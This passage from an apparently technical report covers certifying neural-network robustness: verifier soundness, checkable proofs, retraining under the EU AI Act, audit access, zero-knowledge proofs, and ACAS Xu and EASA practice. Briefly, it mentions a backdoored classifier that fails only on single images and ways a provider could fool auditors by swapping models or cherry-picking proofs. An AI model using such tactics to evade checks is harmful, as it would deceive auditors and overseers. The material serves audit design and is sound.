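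Rounding affects even this check. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must lie strictly inside the perturbation set. If its output violates the claim only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

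Disagreement between tools reveals a false proof only if one of them finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by planting 206 known counterexamples in 26 networks. Its developers train each network to be wrong at the chosen points and both correct and robust almost everywhere else. Verifiers usually try a quick attack before attempting a proof, and this training is meant to make the attack fail so that the proof method itself is tested. Every case in the 2025 competition's version has a counterexample, so a result of "proved" probably means a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The α,β-CROWN team proposed that version, which makes it a weaker test of α,β-CROWN than of its rivals. An assessor would do better to plant new counterexamples and run the provider's exact tool version and settings on them.

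### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can test a counterexample, but a verifier that outputs "proved" normally gives no evidence to check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, put leading verifiers at about 20,000 lines of code, which is too much for anyone to inspect with confidence. The solution is to have the verifier record its proof so that a much smaller program can check it.

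For example, the two-neuron network from the section on computing certificates had a margin of 1.55x₁ − 2.45x₂, with x₁ at least 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.3. To prove that the margin stays positive, the verifier only has to supply two multipliers, 1.55 for the first limit and 2.45 for the second. The checker calculates 1.55 × 0.5 − 2.45 × 0.3 = 0.04, so no allowed input can bring the margin to zero. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. When neurons can be on or off, the proof becomes a tree in which each branch assumes a state for one more neuron and each end point has its own multipliers.

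Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof trees can become enormous, and a method that always kept them short would settle whether NP equals coNP, an open problem in complexity theory. The best pruning algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

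The proof checker also has to be correct. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that is itself subject to rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and comes with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a false claim. Duong and colleagues prioritised speed and wrote an 800-line checker that accepts proofs from different verifiers. It calls Gurobi, a large commercial optimisation program, to settle each end point of the proof tree. Relying on the result therefore largely means trusting Gurobi instead of the verifier, and Duong and colleagues suggest using several such solvers to guard against errors.

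If a certifier is simple enough, its developers can verify the program itself, so it doesn't need separate proofs. Tobler and colleagues did this in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. Their certifier's certified accuracy was within about a quarter of a percentage point of the unverified one's on all three networks, but it handles only simple networks. On CIFAR-10 it reached 36.0% certified accuracy, while the best unverified result they cite at the same perturbation size is 78.1%.

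| Approach | Networks tried | Cost | What the assessor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally verified certifier (Tobler and colleagues) | Up to 1,664 hidden neurons | 17 minutes to 19 hours per network, then 8 milliseconds per image | That the network runs without rounding |
| Certifier that allows for rounding (Murray) | Up to 5,120 hidden neurons | 3 seconds to 3 minutes per network, then up to 16 milliseconds per input | The certifier's Python code, since only the theory has a machine-checked proof |
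| Proof with a small checker (Duong and colleagues) | Several thousand neurons, millions of parameters | An extra run of the checker for each proof | Gurobi, and that the network runs without rounding |
| Proof with a verified checker (Desmartin and colleagues) | Two sets of test problems | 4.6 to 4.8 times the original time for verifying and checking | That the network runs without rounding |

None of these is close to the 138 million parameters of the largest network in the competition. For a network that size, an assessor has to settle for two independent verifiers and a strong attack.

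*TorchLean* (2026) addresses a related gap between the file the verifier reads and the program that runs. It defines the network once, in the proof language Lean, and uses that definition to run the network and to check bounds from outside solvers.

Certificates that rest on sampling do not yet have checkable proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that checkable proofs for probabilistic guarantees would first need a good deal of probability theory in machine-readable form. Until then, the assessor can repeat the sampling, as *Bounding the Black Box* proposes for its own certificates.

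### A true proof about the wrong thing

The AI Act regulates systems and hardly mentions models outside its rules for general-purpose AI. Nolte and colleagues say a system can also contain sensors, databases, user interfaces, network connections, and the steps that process the model's inputs and outputs. They read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component separately and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system.

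Success rates for the parts of a system are hard to combine into one figure for the whole. Suppose the program that finds traffic signs succeeds on 95% of photographs, and the classifier that identifies them has certificates for 85%. If the two fail independently, both succeed on about 81%. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 80% to 85%. Under attack, even 80% is too high, because a small change to the full photograph can also shift where the first program cuts out the sign, and the classifier's certificate doesn't cover a shifted cut-out.

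The X-ray classifier's certificate covers changes of up to two steps out of 255 in the image that reaches the network, but the software first resizes the hospital's file. If it averages blocks of pixels, a change of two steps in the file stays at two steps or less, and the certificate carries over. Bicubic resizing, which is also common, gives some pixels negative weight and can turn two steps into about three. Contrast stretching can amplify changes even more. If an image uses only a quarter of the brightness range, stretching multiplies changes by four, so a certificate for two steps at the network covers only half a step in the file. The smallest possible change to the file is one step, so the certificate covers no change an attacker could make to it. The provider should either verify the whole path from file to label or work out the largest amplification and reduce the claimed perturbation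 size accordingly.

**Compression.** Developers often shrink a network before release by storing its weights less precisely. In the two-neuron network, the second weight was 0.45. If the compressed version can store only multiples of 0.25, the weight becomes 0.5, and the margin changes from 1.55x₁ − 2.45x₂ to 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂. At the original input the margin is still 0.4, so an ordinary test would not reveal a problem. At the worst allowed input it falls from 0.04 to exactly zero, and the claim is no longer true. It is safest to certify the compressed file. Another option is what Murray calls "differential verification", which bounds how far two versions of a network can differ over a set of inputs. If that difference is always smaller than the proven margin, the old certificate still holds, apart from rounding.

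A change to the decision rule can invalidate a certificate even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose doctors complain about missed tumours, and the provider now requires a margin of at least 0.1 before the software reports "healthy". An image whose margin can fall from 0.44 to 0.04 used to keep its label throughout the perturbation set, but now it can lose it. If the verifier reports the lowest proven margin instead of just "proved", the provider can see at once which certificates survive a new threshold.

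### Retraining and the law on modifications

Retraining voids a deterministic certificate, even if the new network is better. The AI Act is less strict and requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications. If a hospital substantially modifies the X-ray classifier, the hospital takes on the provider's duties.

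A certificate can therefore lapse with a single model update, while the legal approval continues for years. A provider can reduce this mismatch by planning for updates in the first assessment. For example, it might commit to retraining monthly, certifying every new version against the same claim on a fresh sample, and releasing it only if certified accuracy is still at least 85%. An update that follows this plan should not be a substantial modification. Whoever did the first assessment should probably review any update that changes the perturbation set.

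How often a provider can re-certify depends on the method. Branch-and-bound takes more than seven days on one machine for the undecided images alone, even on the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks compared in the last section. Murray's check takes under two minutes for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the one-off calculation for the new weights, but the network it checks is much less accurate.

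Reusing old proofs can save some of this work. Branch-and-bound spends much of its time finding which splits are needed, and a slightly retrained network often needs the same ones. For the two-neuron network, the interval method tried five ranges of x₁ and proved three. If retraining changes the weight of 0.45 to 0.44, the provider can prove those three ranges again without repeating the two failed attempts. The proof format of Duong and colleagues looks well suited to this because it leaves out the weights. A provider could give the checker the old proof tree and the new network, and if every end point still holds, the new network is certified without any search. If some fail, the verifier only has to work on those.

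The images a system receives can also change after deployment, even if its weights stay the same. The traffic-sign software can easily check the camera model, image size and exposure against the written domain, and reject whatever falls outside. To detect subtler changes, the provider can collect a random sample of road images each week and count how many the verifier can certify. This takes little effort because the images don't need correct labels. If the verifier certified 90% of images in the original test, the share should stay within about two points of that on 1,000 independent images, and a fall to 80% would mean that the images have changed. A steady share doesn't prove that the images are unchanged, because a network can give the same wrong answer for a snow-covered sign under every perturbation the verifier considers, and still get a certificate for it.

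### What to record with each certificate

Nearly all these checks depend on details that a bare figure such as "85% certified" leaves out. The traffic-sign company could attach a record like this one to its certificate:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.1, with a hash of the installed file, the preprocessing code and the decision rule |
| Tool | Name, version and settings of the verifier, whether "verified" means a proof, and where the proof files are |
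| Number format | 32-bit, with the chip, the library version and one image per batch |
| Perturbation set | Rotation up to 5°, brightness up to 20%, then two steps out of 255 per value, all applied to the cut-out sign before resizing |
| Test sample | 2,000 photographs, with the random procedure, a hash of the image files and a list of exclusions |
| Results | 1,650 proved, each with its lowest proven margin, and 150 counterexamples |
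| Timeouts and unresolved cases | 180 images over the limit of 1,000 seconds, and 20 on which the tool crashed |
| Date | 6 March 2028, valid until any entry above changes |

For a smoothed model, the record also needs the noise level, the number of samples and the confidence level.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. The car's software can recalculate the hash at every start and report a mismatch. The company should take the hash from the file installed in the car, because that file may have been compressed after the training team exported it.

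## Who can audit a certificate and what they need to see

An outsider can use a record like the traffic-sign company's to check the certificate, which involves two tasks. The first is to rerun the verifier on the same file and photographs and see whether it still proves 1,650 of the 2,000 cases. That takes the right files and a computer, and any two competent people should get the same answer. The second is to judge whether the result supports the provider's conclusion. Competent people can disagree about that, for instance about whether rotations of up to 5 degrees cover the way signs lean on real roads.

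An auditor who does only the first job could approve the useless classifier that gives every image the same label, because all its certificates are valid.

### What a robustness audit should cover

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to list what the second job requires. They narrowed 2,890 search results to 74 studies, derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit from them, and asked 128 practitioners in July and August 2026 to rate each one. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". After reading the comments, they added a 44th requirement, about components from other companies. Six of the requirements matter most for certificates:

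- The audit states the claim, the boundary of the system, the disturbances it covers and the reasons for anything it leaves out.
- A written policy sets out what the auditor may inspect, for how long, and how each restriction limits the conclusion.
- The auditor discloses who chose and paid them, and whether they helped to build the system.
- The audit names outside models, data and services on which the system depends, and admits what the auditor could not examine.
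- Somebody reassesses the system after important changes, such as retraining or the discovery of a new attack.
- The report gives the methods, the evidence, the limits and any unresolved problems.

The high agreement is weak evidence that the list works. Fifty-seven percent of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Few people would vote against good documentation, and nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit.

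The practitioners' objections are more informative than their ratings. One warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and several feared that compulsory tools and metrics would exclude better methods. Another said some requirements confused auditing a model with engineering it, and another did not want a reassessment after every minor change. That last objection is reasonable for test results, which a small update may barely affect, but even minor retraining invalidates a strict proof.

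Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies to define how a provider must substantiate a robustness claim rather than mandate a single test, metric or threshold. The advice about tests is convincing, because a standard that accepted only bound propagation would exclude any model too large for that method. They want thresholds to vary by field and risk and to be justified, which would still allow a public authority to set them.

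### What the auditor has to see

Auditors distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documents, data and the company's own test results.

| Evidence to check | What the auditor needs | What black-box access leaves open |
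|---|---|---|
| Proof from a solver or bound propagation | The weights, the architecture and the verifier's settings | Everything, because the verifier cannot run |
| Smoothing certificate | Queries to the base model, the noise level and the sample size | Whether the product adds the noise and takes the vote |
| Estimated failure rate | Queries, with confidence scores for a tool such as RoMA | Whether the disturbances resemble those in use |
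| Certified accuracy | All of the above that apply, plus the sampling procedure and the list of excluded images | Whether the provider chose easy images |

An auditor who relies on sampling still has to know that the model answering the queries is the one on sale, even if sampling seems to avoid the argument over weights. A provider could connect the auditor to a more robust model dishonestly, or to last month's version by mistake. Confirming that the weights are identical isn't enough either, because one of the backdoored classifiers in the last section worked well on batches of ten images and failed on single images. If the product is a device, the auditor can buy one as an ordinary customer and test it. A cloud provider can replace the model the day after the audit, so the auditor would have to keep sampling from an ordinary customer's account.

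Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than queries, partly because the weights make stronger attacks possible. The panda attack, for example, follows the model's gradient, which an auditor can calculate directly with the weights but has to estimate without them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Such access works for every kind of model, carries less risk for the company, and produces evidence about the system's actual behaviour. The two positions are compatible. For certificates, the access an auditor needs depends on the certification method, and an auditor cannot confirm a solver's proof by sending queries.

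*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for companies to withhold a model's weights: they are valuable property, they help attackers, and they can leak training data. A hospital that trained a model on its patients' records may have no right to hand the weights over. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body can demand the weights only with a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If a provider files a proof that nobody can check without the weights, the notified body can easily justify such a request.

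### How to prove a certificate without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Zhong and colleagues apply it to bound propagation. With their system, PANDA, a provider would proceed as follows:

1. Agree on the claim. The image, the perturbation size, the property and the network's architecture are all public. Only the weights and biases are secret.
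2. Convert the weights to whole numbers, because the cryptography does not work with ordinary decimals.
3. Run the bound propagation privately and keep every intermediate result.
4. Commit to the weights and the intermediate results by publishing a short code for each. The codes reveal nothing about the numbers, but the provider can no longer change the numbers without the change showing.
5. Prove that each step of the calculation follows from the one before, using the committed numbers.
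6. Hand over the proof. The auditor checks it against the codes and learns that the bound holds, but not what the weights are.

In the two-neuron network, the provider would commit to the weights 2 and 0.45 and to the result 1.55, then prove that the result equals the first weight minus the second without showing the auditor any of the three numbers.

Step 5 works because a false equation is very unlikely to pass a random check. The provider encodes each table of numbers as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the two sides of an equation match at one point picked at random from about 10⁷⁶, they are almost certainly the same everywhere. Random masks keep the values revealed at that point from exposing the numbers in the tables.

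For the on-off neurons, the provider has to show that the two lines enclosing each ReLU are valid without revealing where they run. For the upper line, the provider only has to prove that it meets the ReLU at both ends of the neuron's range, because the graph never bends downwards in between. The lower line passes through zero with a slope a of either 0 or 1. The provider proves that a·(a − 1) = 0, which is true only for those two slopes, without revealing which one it is. For smoothly curved neurons, Zhong and colleagues show that checking four points is enough: the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve runs parallel to the line.

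### What researchers have built

The earlier system, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), was designed for fairness near a single input, a property closely related to robustness. It could handle models with only about 100 parameters because it lists every combination of neuron states. *FairZK* (2025) reaches 47 million parameters, but it proves a fairness measure for the whole model and does not prove robustness.

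| System | What it shows | Largest network reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Fairness near one input | About 100 parameters | Grows exponentially with the number of neurons |
| *FairZK* | Fairness of the whole model | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Zhong and colleagues, ReLU network | Robustness at one input | 2.9 million parameters | 226 seconds to prove, 10 to check |
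| Zhong and colleagues, curved neurons | Robustness at one input | 2.9 million parameters | About 330 seconds to prove, 14 to check |

Computing the same bound without the secrecy takes less than half a second. Each proof covers only one image, so auditing 2,000 images would be slow but feasible. On a single processor core, the provider would need about five days to generate the proofs, the auditor would need about five hours to check them, and the files would take up 34 gigabytes.

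PANDA has other limits that matter more. Zhong and colleagues tested a version of the code without the secrecy protections, and they warn against using it to protect real weights. They expect the full version to take longer by a small factor. The proof covers a whole-number version of the calculation, and only experiments support the inference from that proof to the model's robustness. They report that a rival system, Azkaban, handles this rounding rigorously but has slower and larger proofs. PANDA also uses bound propagation without branching, so it would leave many true claims unproved.

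A provider could also generate proofs for 10,000 images and show the auditor the best 1,000. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the images after the provider has committed to the weights. But the provider then sees the auditor's test images, which may be confidential patient data, and could use them to tune its next model.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a provider and an auditor verify robustness without revealing their private data to each other. Each side splits each of its numbers into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, keeps one part and sends the other. The two sides then compute the bound together from these parts, and only the auditor learns the result. This takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. The method so far handles only fully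 connected ReLU networks. It also assumes that both sides follow the rules, which is a poor assumption for an audit because a provider who wants to pass could enter the weights of a different model.

*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) proposes proofs for statistical claims based on verifiable randomness. These would stop a provider from drawing samples repeatedly and reporting the most favorable set.

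Even a perfect proof would cover only the committed model, and the auditor would still have to establish that the product uses that model. A second kind of zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model produced a given answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) demonstrates this for DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, although the computation is still heavy. It is simpler for a notified body to sign a confidentiality agreement and use a locked computer on the provider's premises. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful to people without such an agreement, such as a hospital comparing suppliers.

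### Whether the assessors have the staff

Access is of little use to an authority that cannot run a verifier. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) reports that national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country, and that demand for assessments exceeds supply. The paper comes from a team that offers such assessments, but other accounts are similar. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), most member states still lack the capacity to enforce the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a staff shortage at the Commission's AI Office and notes that METR, a private evaluation organisation with a much narrower task, employs 30 people.

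Notified bodies know their products well, but experience with X-ray machines does not teach them to check whether a "verified" result is a proof. They and the authorities could practise this in regulatory sandboxes, where a provider develops a system under an authority's supervision. However, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that sandboxes also require technical, legal and fundamental-rights expertise, so they may add to the shortage of experts at first.

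An auditor with a sound verifier could detect widespread errors by repeating a random sample of the proofs rather than all of them. If 5% of the traffic-sign company's 1,650 certificates were false, a sample of 60, less than 4% of the total, would include at least one false certificate about 95% of the time.

Standard formats could save time on paperwork. After interviews with certification bodies, Brajovic and colleagues propose four short documents covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues want evidence that software can check. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), they add 16 fields to OSCAL, a NIST format that US cloud providers use for security approvals. The new fields include the threshold, the reason for choosing it and the risk it addresses. Their software fills in the file while the model trains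 and adds hashes of the data and weights.

The paper tests this on a medical imaging system and on a credit-scoring model with five automatic checks. One check failed because the ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the required 0.50, and the software opened a repair item. The ratio between men and women passed, at 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80. But the paper also reports a "positive rate" of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.787, below the minimum. The figures may come from different parts of the data or count different outcomes, but a program that reads only "pass" would miss the discrepancy, and a person would have to ask about it.

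The format also needs more fields for certificates, because none of its 16 fields describes a perturbation set or separates proofs from timeouts. With these additions, software could check the hashes, recompute the percentages and flag a missing list of exclusions before an expert opened the file.

### An audit of a 62% claim

Suppose the X-ray provider files a certified accuracy of 62% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The certificates come from randomized smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence, on 1,000 X-rays of 224 by 224 grey pixels. The auditor could ask these questions in order:

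1. Does the radius fit the threat? If an attacker changes all 50,176 pixels equally, a radius of 0.5 covers only 0.5/224 ≈ 0.0022 per pixel, or just over half a step out of 255. Reject the certificate if the provider's risk analysis includes attackers who can move every pixel by one step.
2. When did the provider choose the radius and the pass mark? Reject if the dated test plan is later than the first results.
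3. Where did the 1,000 X-rays come from? Reject if the provider used any of them in development, or dropped some without a recorded reason.
4. What does the 62% count? It should mean 620 images with the right label and a certificate, out of all 1,000. Reject if the provider left out abstentions or counted wrong labels, unless it corrects the figure.
5. Does the hospital receive the smoothed model? Reject if the installed software runs the network once per image, without the noise and the vote.
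6. Does the computation repeat? The full run takes 100 million queries, or about 28 hours at 1,000 a second, but 100 random images take under three hours. Some results will change because the noise is random. Reject if certificates disappear for images whose filed radius was well above 0.5.
7. Do attacks break any certified images? At this confidence level, the provider should expect at most about one false certificate in the whole test. Four or more would occur by chance no more than about once in 50 audits, so reject at four.
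8. Is the level high enough for each class? Allowing for sampling error, the one-sided 95% lower bound on 62% is 59.5%. Reject if the pass mark is 60%, or if the images with tumours fall short of their own minimum.
9. What happens after an update? Reject if the provider intends to keep using the certificate for a retrained model.

The first five questions need only documents and a look at the installed product, so even an authority without a verifier can ask them. If the provider cannot answer one, the auditor should return the file rather than assume the favourable answer.

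An auditor who rejects the certificate may still accept the product, because the Act does not require a certificate and the provider may have other evidence. A provider who fails only the eighth question, and only because of sampling error, could commit in advance to a new test on 3,000 X-rays. If the result were again 62%, the lower bound would be 60.5% and the classifier would pass.

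## How aviation treats proofs about neural networks

The auditor of the X-ray classifier had to compare 62% with a pass mark that no authority had set. Aviation regulators set their limit decades ago. A failure that could destroy an airliner may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers also know what evidence they must produce for each level of danger. If proofs about neural networks can fit into an existing approval system, they are most likely to do so in aviation.

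### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure combines accident statistics with a rough assumption. When regulators drew up the rule for large aircraft, past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse. Nobody could add up every risk before a design was finished, so the regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

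10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target applies to a failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control. Less serious failures may happen more often, and the software behind them needs less scrutiny:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
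| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D |

None of these figures is a failure rate for software. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail because it fails at random, whereas a program with a mistake in it fails every time it receives an input that triggers the mistake. The concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator (Issue 02, March 2024), explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and do not quantify the reliability of software. Testing could not establish such a rate anyway, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

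Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, developers provide evidence about their development process. The standard has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers have to trace code back to requirements, test every requirement and show that the tests exercised the code. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of the tests with formal proofs. Aviation therefore accepted proofs about ordinary software long before the question came up for neural networks.

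*Bounding the Black Box* credits DO-178 with an extraordinary record, with no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software developed under it. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software that pushed the nose down largely did what its requirements specified, but the requirements let it act on a single faulty sensor. Neither checking software against its requirements nor proving that it meets them can correct a bad requirement.

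Much of the usual evidence for certifying aviation software is useless for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication in loops, so a few tests execute nearly every line whatever the weights are, and high coverage is little evidence that the network behaves correctly. A proof about the network's behaviour could supply some of the missing evidence.

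### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had worked out the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Earlier testing had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice in situations that the tests didn't cover.

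In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an early prototype with a solver they had built for the purpose. The system's advice depends on seven inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers chose nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, then trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore has only five inputs, along with 300 ReLU neurons. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" (keep going) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

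| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder at least 17 km away and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. The same | "Clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
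| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advice a strong turn | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |

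The solver proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The cases it settled took about ten days of computing.

The developers responded very differently to the two kinds of refutation. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. There had already been signs of this error in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided after seeing the counterexamples that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. That may well be right, but a regulator should want such decisions in writing, because a developer who may reclassify any counterexample as acceptable can never fail verification.

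### Why five inputs made a difference

Most of the ACAS Xu properties need no test set because the inputs are physical quantities, as in ISO/IEC's example of a global claim. An engineer can write "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead", a claim that a pilot could read and object to, and the proof then covers every such encounter.

The solver also has far less to search with five inputs than with an image. The table gives the developers a reference answer for each situation, whereas nobody has a table of correct labels for all possible X-rays.

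The proved regions can still be very small. Property 3 applies only when both aircraft are flying fast and almost exactly towards each other. It covers about one part in 40 million of the full input range in property 7. At those speeds, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, during which even a strong turn changes the heading by no more than three degrees. The proof rules out the absurd advice "clear of conflict", but it does not show that the network's advice would prevent a collision. Property 7, the only property that covers the whole range of a network's inputs, is also the only one on which the solver reached no result.

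Katz and colleagues also computed ordinary robustness certificates at five arbitrary points for one network. At three of the points, no change of size 0.1 altered the advice, but at another a change of 0.05 did. They concluded that the acceptable size would have to be set separately for each point. They also tried to prove robustness globally, by comparing two copies of a network on any two similar inputs, but this worked only for small networks. Their solver, like others of the time, was subject to rounding errors, so even the successful proofs were not strictly sound.

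### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

When an aircraft follows the network's advice, its position changes, and the network then gives new advice. Individually sensible pieces of advice can still lead to a collision, for instance if the system keeps switching between left and right. Katz and colleagues left analysis of this control loop to future work.

In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer used verification tools to find which advice a network could give in each small region of the input space, then calculated every position the aircraft could reach by following that advice. For simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, they proved that no collision could occur as long as the aircraft moved within stated limits.

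The 2017 prototype did not pass. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran started from collisions and worked backwards to see whether any safe starting position could lead to one. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight. They still found encounters in which the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

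The 130 proofs about individual answers did not rule out an unsafe system. The proofs were correct, but none of the ten properties covered whether the aircraft would stay apart. This is probably the most important result for other sectors, because ACAS Xu is among the easiest useful neural networks to verify. A car's traffic-sign classifier also feeds a control loop, but that loop is harder to verify because its input is a camera image and other road users do not always travel in a straight line.

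### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper is guidance for early applicants and is not binding on its own. It introduces "learning assurance", which covers the training data, the training and the finished model, as a counterpart to DO-178C's process evidence. EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. By default, that excludes every function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

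Formal proof has two roles in the paper. One concerns robustness in adverse conditions, which applicants are to show mainly with test cases such as snow, fog and adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for this objective but limited to local evaluations. The use it describes is an attack that produces no certificate: a solver searches for inputs that fool the model, and the developer adds them to the training data.

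EASA uses stronger wording for the other role, which is checking a model after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware. Before the model can fly, they have to show that the conversion has not damaged its properties, and EASA expects specific methods, "e.g. formal methods", to be necessary for this. Comparing two versions of one model is a much narrower task than proving that the model is safe, and it is the task for which a provider is most likely to be asked to use a verifier.

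EASA also departs from its usual treatment of software by asking applicants to choose performance metrics that let them estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode, and to use the results in the safety assessment. A statistical bound fits this request more directly than certified accuracy.

EASA is still revising its guidance. A proposed Issue 03, on which comments closed on 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Binding rules are further off. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so the Act's robustness duty would reach aircraft through this rulemaking. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence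 consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects. The list includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment, but not formal proof.

### The bearing study

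EASA's most direct work on proofs is ForMuLA, a joint study with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. The test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong answer does not immediately endanger a flight.

The output is a number, so a robustness claim here limits how far the estimate may move when the sensor readings change slightly. The team also checked that the estimator behaves as intended. One natural requirement is monotonicity, meaning that stronger signs of wear must never increase the predicted life. For many products, this is a better kind of claim than a norm bound, because a maintenance engineer can see at once why it matters.

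EASA reports that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the concept paper's objectives. It also concludes that the tools need further development before they scale to larger models, and the study recommends no particular tool. Collins Aerospace (2023) was more optimistic in its slides, which present formal methods as an anticipated way to comply with key objectives and list "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the benefits. The study supports the claim that proofs are possible for a small, well-understood component, but it has little bearing on camera-based systems.

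A larger EASA research project, MLEAP, built on the results. Its test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection for maintenance.

### The FAA and the joint standard

Under its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence needed and expects general standards to follow from experience. None of the principles it lists concerns formal proof; they include using existing regulation as far as possible, moving in small steps and relying on industry standards (FAA, 2024).

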